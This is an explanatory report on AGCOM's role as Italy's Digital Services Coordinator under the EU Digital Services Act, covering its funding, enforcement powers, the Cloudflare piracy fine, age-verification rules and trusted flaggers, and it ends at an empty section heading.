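# AGCOM as Italy's Digital Services Coordinator under the EU Digital Services Act

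## How Italy made AGCOM its Digital Services Coordinator

The Autorità per le Garanzie nelle Comunicazioni (AGCOM) is Italy's independent regulator for telecommunications, the media and postal services. Parliament created it with Law 249 of 1997. Its governing Council consists of a president and four commissioners. AGCOM's *Relazione annuale 2025 sull'attività svolta e sui programmi di lavoro* (2025) lists Giacomo Lasorella as president.

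AGCOM is Italy's Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that supervises and enforces the Digital Services Act (DSA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2065. The DSA sets duties for providers of intermediary services, which transmit, cache or host other people's content, and requires every member state to have a coordinator. It has applied in full since 17 February 2024.

### What the DSA asks of four tiers of service

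The duties are cumulative, so a social network must meet those in the first three rows below, and a very large one must meet those in all four.

| Tier | Examples | Main duties at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediary services | Internet access providers, VPNs, domain-name registries, content delivery networks | Publish a contact point and clear terms; report on content moderation; tell authorities what happened to their orders |
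| Hosting services | Cloud storage, web hosts | Let anyone report illegal content; give users reasons for removals and account restrictions |
| Online platforms | Social networks, marketplaces, app stores | Hear users' complaints; give priority to notices from trusted flaggers (approved expert bodies); label advertising; protect minors |
| Very large platforms and search engines | Services with at least 45 million average monthly EU users that the European Commission has designated | Assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks to society at large; undergo independent audits; open data to researchers |

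A host becomes an online platform when it also spreads its users' content to the public at their request. A video-sharing site does this, but a cloud backup service does not, so it remains only a host. Small firms are exempt from most of the platform duties. AGCOM's *Delibera n. 482/24/CONS* (2024), a resolution on fees, quotes the DSA's guidance that classification depends on a service's technical functions and is decided case by case, so one company can run services in several tiers.

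### Who supervises whom

Under Article 56 of the DSA, the country where a provider has its main establishment supervises it. AGCOM therefore supervises a web host established in Italy even if most of the host's customers are elsewhere in the EU. If a platform is established in Ireland, the Irish coordinator supervises it, however many Italians use it. AGCOM is then only a "coordinator of destination", which can pass on complaints and ask its Irish counterpart to act. A provider from outside the EU is supervised by the country where its legal representative is based, or, if it hasn't appointed one, any member state may act against it.

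The Commission also supervises very large services. It alone enforces the extra duties in the table's last row, including those on systemic risk. It shares enforcement of the other duties with the coordinator of establishment, which can act on a suspected breach only while the Commission has not opened proceedings over the same one. For example, if a very large social network established in Ireland produces a poor risk assessment, only the Commission can act. If the network suspends accounts without giving reasons, either the Commission or the Irish coordinator can act, but AGCOM cannot pursue either failing itself.

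This leaves AGCOM with direct authority over little of what Italians complain about. Every user complaint in its coordinator's report for 2025, the *Relazione annuale dell'Autorità per le Garanzie nelle Comunicazioni*, concerned a platform established outside Italy.

### An appointment by emergency decree

AGCOM's appointment is in Article 15 of the Italian government's *Decreto-legge 15 settembre 2023, n. 123* (2023), known as the Caivano decree after a town near Naples. Much of the decree is unrelated to digital services. Its first article provides up to €30 million for public works in Caivano, including the repair of a sports centre, and later articles deal with juvenile crime and truancy. The provisions immediately before Article 15 concern children online and cover parental controls, age checks for pornographic sites (which Parliament added) and media literacy.

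The government's official reason was child safety. In the preamble it declared an extraordinary and urgent need to protect minors better in cyberspace, and Article 15 itself links the appointment to online pornography and other illegal content. That link is real but covers only a small part of the DSA, which also regulates matters such as advertising labels and the vetting of marketplace traders. The government probably also wanted to meet the EU deadline, although the preamble doesn't mention it. Member states had until 17 February 2024 to name a coordinator, and a decree-law takes effect immediately.

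AGCOM's English summaries misstate the legal form of Decree-Law No. 123. The summary in its report for 2025 calls it "Legislative Decree No. 123", while the Italian text of the same report correctly uses *decreto-legge* (decree-law). The government issues a decree-law on its own authority in urgent cases, under Article 77 of the Constitution, and the measure lapses unless Parliament converts it into law within 60 days. A legislative decree is one the government adopts after Parliament has delegated the power to do so.

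On 30 October 2023, before Parliament had converted the decree, AGCOM, acting as coordinator, signed an agreement with the Commission, following the French and Irish regulators. The headline of Agence Europe's *Network of coordinators under DSA, European Commission approves Italy's designation* (2023) is misleading, since the DSA gives the Commission no power to approve a coordinator, and the article itself reports only an administrative agreement. The agreement was meant to help the Commission with its own supervision. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission services sign administrative arrangement with Italian media regulator*, the two sides would build expertise in spotting systemic risks, such as disinformation and harm to minors, and exchange data, methods and technical tools. Nothing in that notice gives AGCOM enforcement powers over very large platforms.

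Law 159 of 13 November 2023 then converted the decree with amendments. Italy's official gazette, the Gazzetta Ufficiale (2023), published it on 14 November, when the 60 days allowed for conversion were almost over. The DSA began to apply in full three months later.

### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 designates AGCOM. Paragraph 2 requires the competition authority, the data protection authority and every other competent national authority to give AGCOM any cooperation it needs as coordinator. The authorities may set out the details in memoranda of understanding, but progress on these has been slow. AGCOM set up a working group in 2024 to prepare them. At the end of 2025 it was still in talks with administrative and judicial authorities, and it listed formal arrangements among its aims for 2026. In the meantime the other authorities must still cooperate, but without agreed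 procedures they have to decide case by case who handles what.

Paragraph 3 lets AGCOM write its own procedures for the role and requires it, in wording close to the DSA's, to act impartially, transparently and promptly. AGCOM has used this power to write rules on users' complaints and on approving trusted flaggers and out-of-court dispute bodies. Paragraph 4 amends Law 249/1997 to add the coordinator's role to AGCOM's functions and to allow fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

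Paragraph 5 covers staffing and funding. It adds 23 posts to AGCOM's authorised staff: one manager, 20 officials and two operational staff. The government estimated the cost at €4,005,457 for 2024, dipping slightly in 2026 and then rising steadily to €5,694,052 a year from 2033. To pay for this, the decree created a levy of 0.135 per thousand of turnover on providers of intermediary services established in Italy. AGCOM could change the rate by its own reasoned resolution, up to a ceiling of 0.5 per thousand.

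For a provider with a turnover of €200 million, the arithmetic is:

- at the starting rate, €200,000,000 × 0.000135 = €27,000 a year;
- at the ceiling, €200,000,000 × 0.0005 = €100,000 a year.

The drafters must have assumed that intermediaries established in Italy had a combined turnover of about €29.7 billion, which is the 2024 cost divided by the levy rate. It is hard to tell whether they were right. AGCOM was supposed to draw up the list of payers with help from the national statistics institute, Istat, and the revenue agency, and to collect the first payments by 1 March 2024, but it published the resolution setting out how to pay only on 4 September. When the Council fixed the 2025 levy that November, it left the rate unchanged, explaining that it still had no consolidated figures for the 2024 yield. It also exempted providers with €500,000 or less in taxable revenue, who would each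 have owed at most €67.50.

Until AGCOM has a list of the providers that fall under the DSA, it cannot be sure it knows every firm it is supposed to supervise, so the missing list affects supervision as well as the levy. In 2025 AGCOM was still mapping these providers, with Istat matching them to official business codes, and it planned to finish in 2026.

From 2024, paragraph 6 allowed AGCOM to borrow up to ten staff from other public bodies until its hiring competitions ended. Their home administrations kept paying their basic salaries, and AGCOM paid the supplements out of the levy.

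### How many people do the work

AGCOM's *Relazione tecnico finanziaria* (2024), the financial annex to the levy resolution, estimated that the coordinator's role would require 14.7 full-time-equivalent staff and cost €3.91 million in 2025. That is about 4% of the €94.5 million AGCOM expected to spend that year on all its tasks.

AGCOM's figures don't show whether the 23 posts are filled. The 14.7 full-time equivalents may reflect a shortfall, but AGCOM counted each one at about €256,000, which includes a share of rent, computer systems and the cost of the Council itself. At that rate, 23 people would cost nearly €5.9 million, well above the €4.1 million in the decree for 2025. AGCOM wrote that it would count new recruits at their actual cost, which would leave room for the staff the law provides. Its report for 2025 also gives a figure of about 35 employees who support the European Board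 for Digital Services (the group of national coordinators) and its working groups in some way, but many of them presumably have other jobs at AGCOM.

### The levy since January 2026

The funding rules in Article 15 are out of date because the 2026 budget law, *Legge 30 dicembre 2025 n. 199* (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025), replaced AGCOM's separate sector levies with a general levy of 2 per thousand of revenue. The new levy covers telecoms, post, media, publishing and digital services. The digital services category expressly includes the DSA's intermediary services when they fall under no other category.

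The budget law ends the earlier system of market levies but does not mention Article 15, so the end of the 0.135 rate is an inference, though a fairly safe one. AGCOM's 2025 declaration had a separate entry for the coordinator's levy, but its 2026 form does not, and intermediary services now appear under the general levy.

At 2 per thousand, the provider in the example would owe €400,000, nearly fifteen times the old €27,000. The real increase is smaller for many firms, because they paid the coordinator's levy on top of whatever they already owed AGCOM in other sectors, while the new levy funds all of AGCOM's work. AGCOM's *Guida al versamento del contributo all'Autorità per l'anno 2026* also sets a lower rate of 1.4 per thousand for telecoms companies for the first year, so an internet access provider with the same revenue would owe €280,000.

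The change in who pays is arguably more important than the rate. The old levy applied only to providers established in Italy, which left out the foreign platforms that the complaints were about. The new levy applies to revenue earned in Italy, even if a company based abroad books it. A platform established in Ireland that earns money from Italian users therefore helps fund AGCOM, although AGCOM still cannot supervise it directly.

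### How independent is AGCOM?

Article 50 of the DSA requires a coordinator to have enough money, staff and technical means, and enough autonomy in managing its budget. The coordinator must act with complete independence, free from outside influence, and take no instructions from any public authority or private party.

The Senate and the Chamber of Deputies appoint AGCOM's four commissioners. The President of the Republic appoints its president on a proposal from the Prime Minister, in agreement with the minister for economic development. Gherardi described this process in *Digital Services Act*, a 2025 assessment for the Italian rights group CILD, which worked with the European network Liberties. Gherardi concluded that Italy complied fairly well overall and that AGCOM's independence had a sound basis in statute, but saw a risk of political influence in these appointments. Gherardi had a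 similar doubt about the selection of officials. AGCOM named Giulio Votano director of its coordinator office in September 2024. Criteria such as merit and expertise existed on paper, but Gherardi found no clear information on how AGCOM made the choice in practice.

Article 50 governs a coordinator's conduct and resources, but it does not forbid parliaments or governments from choosing regulators. Gherardi describes how politicians could influence AGCOM but cites no case of one steering a decision. On business influence, the assessment found clear rules on conflicts of interest and on moves between public and private jobs, but Italy has no specific law on lobbying. For an authority that deals with large technology companies, that gap seems a more practical worry than political influence.

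Gherardi considered it a point in AGCOM's favour that providers, not a ministry, pay for the coordinator's work. CILD filed a freedom-of-information request for the office's current budget but did not obtain it. AGCOM had published its €3.91 million estimate a few months earlier, but that figure covers the coordinator's role across several departments, not just the office.

The assessment predates the 2026 levy, which gives AGCOM a broader source of income at a rate fixed by statute. AGCOM no longer depends on a small levy whose yield it could not predict, but it has lost some control over its funding. Under Article 15 it could raise the coordinator's levy by itself, up to the ceiling. From 2029 it can propose changes to the general rate, to a maximum of 2.5 per thousand and in steps of no more than 0.1 a year, but the Prime Minister, who also proposes AGCOM's president, must approve each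 change.

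## Powers over intermediaries, orders and users' complaints

AGCOM has all the enforcement powers in Article 51 of the DSA over intermediaries established in Italy. It can demand information from the provider and from anyone else who may know about a suspected breach through their work, such as the provider's auditors. It can inspect premises, copy documents and question staff, although it may record their answers only if they consent. Once it establishes a breach, it can order the provider to stop, impose remedies and fine it, or it can accept commitments from the provider and make them binding. It can take interim measures if waiting for the end of an investigation would risk serious harm.

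AGCOM can seek to cut users off from a service only as a last resort. It must first have exhausted its other powers, and the breach must still be causing serious harm. It then requires the provider's management to adopt an action plan. If that fails and the breach amounts to a criminal offence that threatens people's lives or safety, AGCOM can ask a court to restrict access temporarily, normally for four weeks. It could not do so merely because a platform failed to explain its suspensions. Before applying to the court, AGCOM must give interested parties at least two weeks to comment.

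### Fines, and three duties without one

The Italian government used the Caivano decree to add the penalties to Law 249/1997, as Article 1(32-bis). Each penalty is a maximum, and AGCOM must take account of the breach's seriousness, consequences and duration, and whether the provider had committed it before. Providers can't settle early for a reduced sum, although Italian law allows this for many other administrative fines.

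| Conduct | Maximum penalty | Provider with €200 million turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of a listed DSA duty | 6% of worldwide annual turnover | €12 million |
| Wrong, incomplete or missing information; refusal of an inspection | 1% of worldwide annual turnover | €2 million |
| Continued failure to obey a decision | 5% of average daily worldwide turnover, per day | About €27,400 a day |

The maximum daily penalty is €200 million divided by 365, times 0.05, or about €27,400. This is slightly more than the same provider would have paid in a whole year under the original coordinator's levy.

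The 6% fine applies only to the articles listed in paragraph 32-bis, which omits Articles 25, 31 and 32. Article 25 bans deceptive design on online platforms, such as making a subscription harder to cancel than to start. Article 31 requires marketplaces to build their sites so that traders can give buyers the information the law demands. Under Article 32, a marketplace that learns a trader has sold an illegal product must tell the buyers. The omission looks like an oversight, because the list includes Article 45, on voluntary codes of conduct. But Parliament amended this passage when it converted the decree, and the three articles are still missing from the text in force in April 2024.

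Other laws fill part of the gap. Article 25 doesn't apply to practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers, and in Italy the competition authority and the data protection authority can fine companies for those practices. The decree doesn't make any other authority responsible for punishing breaches of Articles 31 and 32. Presumably, AGCOM can still order a marketplace to comply with them and, under an older provision of Law 249/1997, fine it for disobeying the order, but not for the original breach.

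### How a complaint proceeds

Article 53 of the DSA entitles any user in Italy to complain to AGCOM about a provider's breach of the regulation, wherever the provider is established. AGCOM's *Delibera n. 25/25/CONS* (2025) sets out the procedure. The complaint must identify the user and the provider, state its subject and the approximate period, and describe the breach, with any supporting documents. Officials can close a complaint without putting it to the Council if it lacks this information or is plainly unfounded, but they must tell the user.

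If an Italian marketplace suspends a seller without giving a reason, the seller can complain to AGCOM, which has 45 days to collect evidence and either close the complaint or open a formal case. If it opens a case, it sends the complaint to the marketplace, which gets at least 20 days to respond, and the seller can then reply. Either side can ask for a hearing. The Council must decide within 90 days of the notice that opened the case. AGCOM can pause this deadline for up to 60 days to investigate further, and the Council can extend it by up to 60 more, so the seller could wait 255 days in all.

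If the marketplace is established in Ireland, AGCOM has 60 days to close the complaint or forward it to the Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, with a reasoned opinion if it thinks one is appropriate. After forwarding it, AGCOM can only pass on to the seller any updates it receives from Ireland, and the DSA sets no deadline for the Irish coordinator's decision.

### Where the complaints went

AGCOM received eight complaints in 2024. One was about a platform established in Italy, and AGCOM investigated it but found no grounds to proceed. In 2025 AGCOM received about 170 (the English summary of its report gives 160), none of them about an Italian provider. Users mostly complained about disproportionate restrictions, suspensions without proper reasons, and internal complaint systems that they couldn't reach or that gave unclear answers. Sixteen complained that a platform had ignored the decision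 of an out-of-court dispute body.

AGCOM forwarded 38 of these complaints: 34 to Ireland, three to the Netherlands and one to Luxembourg. It closed the rest, nearly four in five, as incomplete or unfounded. The English summary also wrongly implies that AGCOM forwarded all the complaints. AGCOM doesn't say how many of the closed complaints were incomplete and how many were unfounded. A better form might help if most were incomplete, but many unfounded complaints would suggest that users misunderstand what the DSA covers.

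None of the 38 had reached a final outcome when AGCOM wrote its report. The Irish coordinator had agreed with AGCOM's opinion in one case and passed it to the Commission. AGCOM had heard nothing about the results of the other 37.

AGCOM blamed the delays on the lack of common deadlines across the EU. A suspension stays in force while coordinators handle the complaint, so delay alone can cost a business its income. AGCOM also warned of unequal treatment, because only users of Italian platforms have a timetable for their complaints. It planned to look into the causes during 2026. The criticism seems fair, though Ireland's workload probably explains some of the delay. Many of the largest platforms have their EU base there, so Coimisiún na Meán receives complaints about them from the whole EU. Some of AGCOM's 34 complaints may also have arrived late in the year.

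Under Article 58, if AGCOM, as a coordinator of destination, suspects a breach that harms users in Italy, it can ask the coordinator of establishment to assess the matter and take the necessary measures. AGCOM must set out the facts, the provisions at issue and the harm, and can suggest specific measures. The other coordinator must reply within two months with its assessment and any action it has taken or plans to take, although requests for further information pause that period. It may conclude that there was no breach. If it doesn't reply, or if the European Board for Digital Services disagrees with its assessment, the Board can refer the matter to the Commission, which can ask the coordinator to review the matter.

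A coordinator cannot make an Article 58 request once the Commission has opened an investigation into the same suspected breach, which rules out requests over some complaints about very large platforms. AGCOM's report for 2025 mentions no such request. Several of the 34 complaints sent to Ireland presumably raised the same problem, and an obvious step would be to combine the best-documented ones into a single request.

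### No fine yet under the DSA

AGCOM's reports for 2024 and 2025 record no fine under the DSA itself. AGCOM can open cases against Italian providers on its own initiative, but it still lacks a complete list of these providers.

AGCOM left the mapping of these providers until 2025, the DSA's second year. Besides working with Istat, it began reviewing databases of intermediaries and consulting specialist bodies, but it had not finished by the end of that year. Business codes alone are not enough to identify which firms the DSA covers, because they don't show how a service works. A newspaper's website that publishes readers' comments, for example, resembles an online platform, but the DSA makes an exception where the comments are only a minor feature of another service and cannot be separated from it. AGCOM is co-leading the Board's work on how to interpret this exception, and colleagues in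 the same working group are studying what counts as a provider and as its main establishment.

### Orders to remove content or identify users

National authorities can also send orders directly to intermediaries, including foreign ones. Article 9 of the DSA covers orders to act against illegal content, and Article 10 covers orders to supply information about a particular user. The power to issue these orders must come from other EU or national law, such as copyright law, because neither article creates it. Under the DSA, an order must include its legal basis, the reasons for it and the ways to challenge it, and the provider must report whether and when it complied. The authority sends a copy of the order to its own country's coordinator, which shares it with all the other coordinators.

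No Italian court or other authority notified AGCOM of such an order in 2024 or 2025. Some probably issued orders but don't yet follow the notification procedure, which would fit with the slow progress on cooperation agreements. Consob, the financial markets regulator, can issue what AGCOM regards as Article 9 orders, and the two began work on a protocol in 2025.

AGCOM counted two Article 9 orders and four Article 10 orders that year. It did not include the 61 copyright orders it sent to internet access providers and Google between 15 September and the end of December, after it had amended its copyright rules to include the duty to report back.

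AGCOM based both Article 9 orders on Italy's anti-piracy law, Law 93/2023. One required Microsoft to remove from its Bing search engine every domain name that AGCOM had ordered blocked. Microsoft complied and promptly reported that it had.

The other went to Cloudflare, a US company that carries traffic for many websites and runs a public DNS resolver, which translates domain names into numerical IP addresses. In *Delibera n. 49/25/CONS* of 18 February 2025, AGCOM ordered it to stop resolving the domain names and routing traffic to the IP addresses that rights holders had reported through Piracy Shield, the platform for blocking illegal streams of football and other live events. Italian law gives providers 30 minutes to act on a notice. According to PPC Land's *Cloudflare faces €14.2 million fine from Italian regulator over piracy enforcement*, AGCOM had invited Cloudflare in May 2024 to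 register with the platform and received no answer.

Cloudflare neither carried out the order nor reported back. In resolution 333/25/CONS, AGCOM fined the company under the anti-piracy law for disobeying the order. Failing to report back breached the DSA, and AGCOM referred that breach to ANACOM, the Portuguese coordinator, because Cloudflare's legal representative in the EU is in Portugal.

The fine was €14,247,698.56, according to Punto Informatico's *Prima vittoria di AGCOM*. AGCOM adopted it on 29 December 2025 and notified Cloudflare on 8 January 2026. Commissioner Elisa Giomi voted against, Il Sole 24 Ore reported.

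### Cloudflare's challenge

Cloudflare appealed against the fine on 8 March 2026. Writing for the company in *Standing up for the open Internet*, Nemeroff and Terrell argued that the law caps such fines at 2% of turnover in the country concerned. That would have limited the fine to about €140,000, but AGCOM had used worldwide revenue. They also objected to Piracy Shield itself, because thousands of sites can share one IP address and blocking it can take down sites unrelated to piracy. They wrote that the system had once cut off Google Drive for over 12 hours. Cloudflare has an interest in the matter, but Nemeroff and Terrell also cite a University of Twente study from September 2025, which found that the system routinely blocked legitimate sites for months.

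By their account, the Commission sent a letter on 13 June 2025 criticising the lack of oversight in Piracy Shield. On 23 December, the Lazio administrative court, which hears challenges to AGCOM's decisions, ordered AGCOM to give Cloudflare the records behind the blocking orders. AGCOM imposed the fine six days later. It then offered to let Cloudflare inspect some of the records at AGCOM's premises in Naples.

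Cloudflare challenged the blocking order, arguing that only the Portuguese authority had jurisdiction and that AGCOM could not bind a company established abroad. It also complained that AGCOM had not given it a hearing or checked the rights holders' reports. The court dismissed the challenges to both the order and the fine in judgment 13201/2026. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Piracy Shield* dates the ruling to 17 July 2026, while Digital Policy Alert's *Administrative court dismissed Cloudflare's appeal and confirmed EUR 14.25 million fine* gives 24 June, perhaps the day the judges deliberated. Cloudflare said it would appeal, which would take the case to the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court. Unless that court overturns the ruling, AGCOM can enforce anti-piracy orders against a provider that another country supervises under the DSA.

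### Requests for information about users

AGCOM used three of the four Article 10 orders to try to find out who was behind an app that illegally showed live broadcasts. Google answered, and the French hosting company OVH did so after the deadline. Cloudflare refused, saying that it was not established in Europe and that AGCOM should use American law instead, for example through a mutual legal assistance treaty. That answer is weak because the DSA applies to any intermediary that offers services to users in the EU. It is also hard to reconcile with Cloudflare's argument in court that Portugal was responsible for the company.

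The fourth order asked Meta for information relating to Facebook, as part of AGCOM's work on protecting minors. Meta refused, arguing that Article 10 gives AGCOM no power to open proceedings against it or to request information about one of its users. Meta is right that Article 10 alone creates no such power, but AGCOM was relying on the Caivano decree's rules on pornography. The dispute therefore depends on whether Italian law can impose this duty on a company established in Ireland. AGCOM opened a case against Meta under the general information-request provision of Law 249/1997 and had not reached a final decision by the time of its report for 2025. It did not use the DSA's 1% fine, which Ireland or the Commission would have had to impose.

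### Age checks on pornography sites

AGCOM's strongest power to block websites also comes from national law. Article 13-bis of the Caivano decree requires websites and video-sharing platforms that distribute pornography in Italy to verify that their users are adults. If a site fails to do so, AGCOM gives it 20 days to comply and can then have it blocked until it does. Such a block requires neither a court order nor a criminal offence, unlike a restriction under Article 51 of the DSA.

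AGCOM's *Delibera n. 96/25/CONS* (2025) sets the technical rules for age verification. An independent certified body, or an app on the user's phone, supplies proof of age, and the user must provide it again for each session. ANSA describes the system as based on "double anonymity": the body that issues the proof doesn't learn which site the user wants to visit, and the site doesn't learn who the user is. AGCOM is working on an Italian age-verification app in an EU pilot with five other coordinators, and aims to have it ready by the end of 2026.

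The Commission responded to the draft rules with a detailed opinion. In the EU procedure for notifying technical rules, this is a formal warning that a measure may obstruct the single market. AGCOM said it had taken the fullest account of the opinion. The final rules took effect on 12 November 2025 for sites established in Italy and on 1 February 2026 for others, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Pornographic content, blocking for minors will start in 2026 for foreign sites*. AGCOM's list of sites includes Pornhub, YouPorn and xHamster, according to Biometric Update's *Italy's regulator releases list of adult platforms covered by age verification law*.

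AGCOM had little difficulty enforcing the rules against Onlab, an Italian company that ran sites without age checks. After Onlab ignored a 20-day warning, AGCOM ordered internet providers to block the sites. *Delibera n. 74/26/CONS* (2026), one of the two blocking orders, records Onlab's arguments that the rules applied only to sites with a significant number of users and that the checks were so convoluted that their real purpose was to limit access. The Lazio court rejected Onlab's challenges on 16 April 2026, the European Audiovisual Observatory reported.

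Companies based elsewhere in the EU had more success. On 7 April the same court had ruled on challenges by four of them, including Aylo Freesites, which runs Pornhub from Cyprus, and Hammy Media, the company behind xHamster. It annulled part of the resolution, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Administrative Court for Lazio partially annulled Communications Regulatory Authority's resolution*. Particle News' *Italian court delays age verification rules for EU-based porn sites* reports that the judges accepted the aim of protecting children but held that AGCOM could not apply the rules automatically to platforms based in other member states. Under the EU's e-commerce directive, an online service is normally regulated by the country where it is established. Before imposing its own measures, Italy must ask that country to act and, if it doesn't, notify the Commission. The rules still apply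 to sites based in Italy or outside the EU.

The Court of Justice of the European Union set out much the same conditions on 16 June 2026, in a French case about age checks. According to *Servizi della società dell'informazione* (2026), a member state can require age checks from a pornography site established elsewhere in the EU, since protecting minors is a matter of public policy. Except in urgent cases, it must first ask the home state to take adequate measures and notify both that state and the Commission of its plans. The court also noted that the French measures seemed to be decisions against individual sites. AGCOM can therefore still pursue Pornhub, but it must normally ask Cyprus to act first.

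In July 2026 AGCOM had another site, Escort Advisor, blocked for lacking age checks, and internet providers had two days to apply the block (Galluccio, 2026, *Escort Advisor bloccato in Italia*). La Repubblica's *Siti porno, verifica dell'età a singhiozzo* reported that nearly all sites were evading the age-check rules and that fines would begin in September.

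## Approving trusted flaggers and out-of-court dispute bodies

AGCOM cannot supervise the foreign platforms that most Italians use, but it can approve Italian organisations that those platforms must deal with. Under Article 22 of the DSA it approves trusted flaggers, whose notices of illegal content get priority. Under Article 21 it certifies out-of-court dispute bodies, which review platforms' moderation decisions. Neither kind of organisation can force a platform to remove or restore a post.

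### What a trusted flagger can do

A trusted flagger uses the same reporting system as ordinary users, but the platform must give its notices priority and decide on them without undue delay. If a flagger reports a post as incitement to racial hatred, the platform must still judge whether the post is illegal and may leave it up.

A trusted flagger's notice puts some pressure on the platform, because a host that knows about illegal content and does nothing can lose its protection from liability, and a notice that makes the illegality obvious counts as knowledge. The same is true of an ordinary user's notice, but a platform may be more willing to trust an approved expert.

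An applicant must pass all three tests in Article 22(2):

- it has particular expertise in detecting, identifying and reporting illegal content;
- it is independent of every online platform provider;
- it prepares its notices diligently, accurately and objectively.

The independence test concerns only an applicant's ties to platforms. An applicant may have ties to a government, a political cause or paying clients, and doubts about those ties fall mainly under the objectivity test. AGCOM's *Regolamento di procedura per il riconoscimento della qualifica di segnalatore attendibile* (2024), the rules attached to resolution 283/24/CONS, goes slightly further by requiring officials to give great weight to conflicts between an applicant's business or institutional work and its role as a flagger. Platform funding is acceptable if its share is too small to influence the applicant.

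### From application to revocation

Any organisation established in Italy can apply, but individuals cannot. The applicant chooses its fields from AGCOM's list, which includes counterfeiting and crimes against animals, and supplies evidence such as accounts, a staff plan and a procedure for correcting mistakes. If essential information is missing, AGCOM asks for it, and the application fails unless the applicant replies within ten days.

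AGCOM has 60 days to decide on a complete application. Officials can pause the deadline for up to 30 days to ask for more documents, and the Council can add another 30, so a decision can take 120 days. The status lasts three years, and the flagger can apply to renew it for three more.

Most of the 19 respondents to the draft rules wanted a term longer than three years, usually five. AGCOM's *Delibera n. 283/24/CONS* (2024) kept the three-year term so that AGCOM could check on flaggers, but added the renewal as a concession. Two associations asked AGCOM to exclude profit-making companies to preserve neutrality. AGCOM refused because the DSA contains no such limit. Four of the respondents have since become trusted flaggers, and all four work to protect intellectual property.

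A trusted flagger must publish a report and send it to AGCOM by 31 January each year. The report sets out how many notices the flagger sent to each host, what kind of content they concerned and what the host did about them. A flagger that doesn't report can lose its status.

Any interested party can send AGCOM evidence that a flagger no longer meets the criteria for trusted status. If AGCOM opens a revocation case, the flagger has 30 days to respond, and the case should end within 60 days, or 90 if officials need more information. AGCOM also suspends the flagger during the investigation if the evidence of poor notices comes from a platform, but the rules don't provide for suspension if it comes from a user whose posts a platform has removed.

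### Who has the status

AGCOM counted 16 applications in 2025, of which it approved ten and closed six without approval. Not all ten were both filed and approved that year. AGCOM approved FAPAV, the film and television industry's anti-piracy federation, on 28 January 2026. Argo Business Solutions had applied in October 2024, according to AGCOM's *Delibera 26/25/CONS* (2025).

At least two more approvals followed in 2026, which brings the total to at least twelve:

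| Main field | Trusted flaggers |
|---|---|
| Intellectual property and fraud | Argo Business Solutions, Barzanò & Zanardo, FPM, SP Tech, Kopjra, FAPAV |
| Protection of under-18s | Telefono Azzurro, Meter |
| Intimate images shared without consent | Permesso Negato |
| Illegal products, data protection and fraud | ABI Lab, a banking research consortium |
| Privacy, intellectual property, bullying and sexual content | Tutela Digitale |
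| Hate speech, privacy and intellectual property | Italian Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists (AGE) |

Half of the twelve trusted flaggers mainly protect intellectual property, which is unsurprising because rights holders already paid specialists to find and report infringements, and the DSA encourages trade associations to apply. None of the twelve covers elections and disinformation, although AGCOM's list of fields includes them.

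AGCOM can also narrow a flagger's remit within a field. It approved Telefono Azzurro, a children's helpline, on 8 April 2025 in resolution 91/25/CONS. The approval covers seven fields, including bullying, sexual content and incitement to self-harm, but only for content concerning people up to the age of 18.

### An approval and a refusal

The European Digital Content Integrity committee (EDCI), a non-profit body in Salerno, applied on 22 April 2025, four days after its members set it up. Its application covered seven fields, including terrorism, hate speech and counterfeiting. AGCOM refused the application on 30 July in *Delibera n. 208/25/CONS* (2025).

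EDCI easily passed the independence test because it had no links to platforms and its only funding came from its members. It failed the other two tests. It named a team of three but never supplied their CVs, although AGCOM asked repeatedly. As evidence of experience, it offered three notices that individual members had sent before the committee existed. It described its checks for errors only in general terms.

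AGCOM's reasoning seems sound, but the drafting was careless. At one point the resolution names "Codici" instead of EDCI as having failed to prove its case, which suggests that officials reused text from another decision.

EDCI could qualify despite being new. AGCOM's 2024 resolution had promised newcomers some flexibility if they could show the necessary skills. But AGCOM also asks what each applicant would add, because recital 61 of the DSA calls for limiting the number of trusted flaggers so that the priority given to their notices keeps its value.

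Tutela Digitale, a Bologna company that protects clients' reputations online, had a much fuller record. AGCOM's *Delibera n. 205/26/CONS* (2026) approved it on 29 July 2026, two months after it applied. The company had worked in the field since 2017 and supplied CVs, accounts and a description of its case-management software. A second person reviews its assessments, and it withdraws notices that turn out to be wrong. By its own account, it handled over 21,000 links between 2019 and 2025 and had more than 15,000 items removed or delisted from search results.

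Neither applicant had taken part in the platforms' own voluntary flagging schemes. AGCOM held this against EDCI but excused it in Tutela Digitale's case because of the company's record. That record is good evidence of experience but weaker evidence of accuracy, since platforms sometimes remove lawful content.

AGCOM rightly accepted the company's income from clients as evidence that it did not depend on platforms. But those clients pay it to get content taken down, so it has a reason to judge content illegal when they want it removed. The company told AGCOM that it weighs freedom of expression in each case, and its ethics code requires staff to declare conflicts of interest and step aside. It had also applied for eight fields and dropped four after AGCOM's questions, including the one that covers defamation, where its own conflict of interest would probably have been sharpest.

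### Intimate images and deepfakes

According to its public list, AGCOM approved Permesso Negato as a trusted flagger on 3 December 2025 for intimate images shared without consent, sextortion (blackmail with sexual images) and non-consensual sexual deepfakes. A woman who finds an AI-made nude image of herself on a large social network can therefore ask Permesso Negato to report it, and the network must give that notice priority.

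Other flaggers can also act, because AGCOM's definition of online bullying includes sharing images of other people without their consent, "including by deepfake", and its privacy field covers manipulated images. Telefono Azzurro and Meter are approved in both fields for under-18s, and Tutela Digitale is approved in both without an age limit.

Only online platforms have to give priority to trusted flaggers' notices, and the DSA exempts small firms from this duty. If someone copies the image to a private website or a small forum, Permesso Negato can still report it, but the host does not have to handle that notice first.

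### Priority without a dedicated channel

In its report for 2025, AGCOM found that platforms' technical and organisational arrangements did not match the priority that trusted flaggers have in law. It said that platforms had too few dedicated channels and that automated processing slowed the intake of notices. A flagger that has to use the same form as everyone else depends on the platform's software to recognise it, and the software presumably sometimes fails to.

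AGCOM does not name any platform here, give response times or report the platforms' explanations. The DSA requires platforms to take the measures needed to give flaggers priority but doesn't prescribe a separate channel, so they can argue that an ordinary form is enough if the system behind it sorts the notices properly.

Response times would show whether it does. Flaggers' annual reports must include the number of notices and the action taken, but not how long the platform took. AGCOM planned regular meetings with flaggers in 2026 to get more information, and could ask them for response times.

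### The dispute over AGE and Setteottobre

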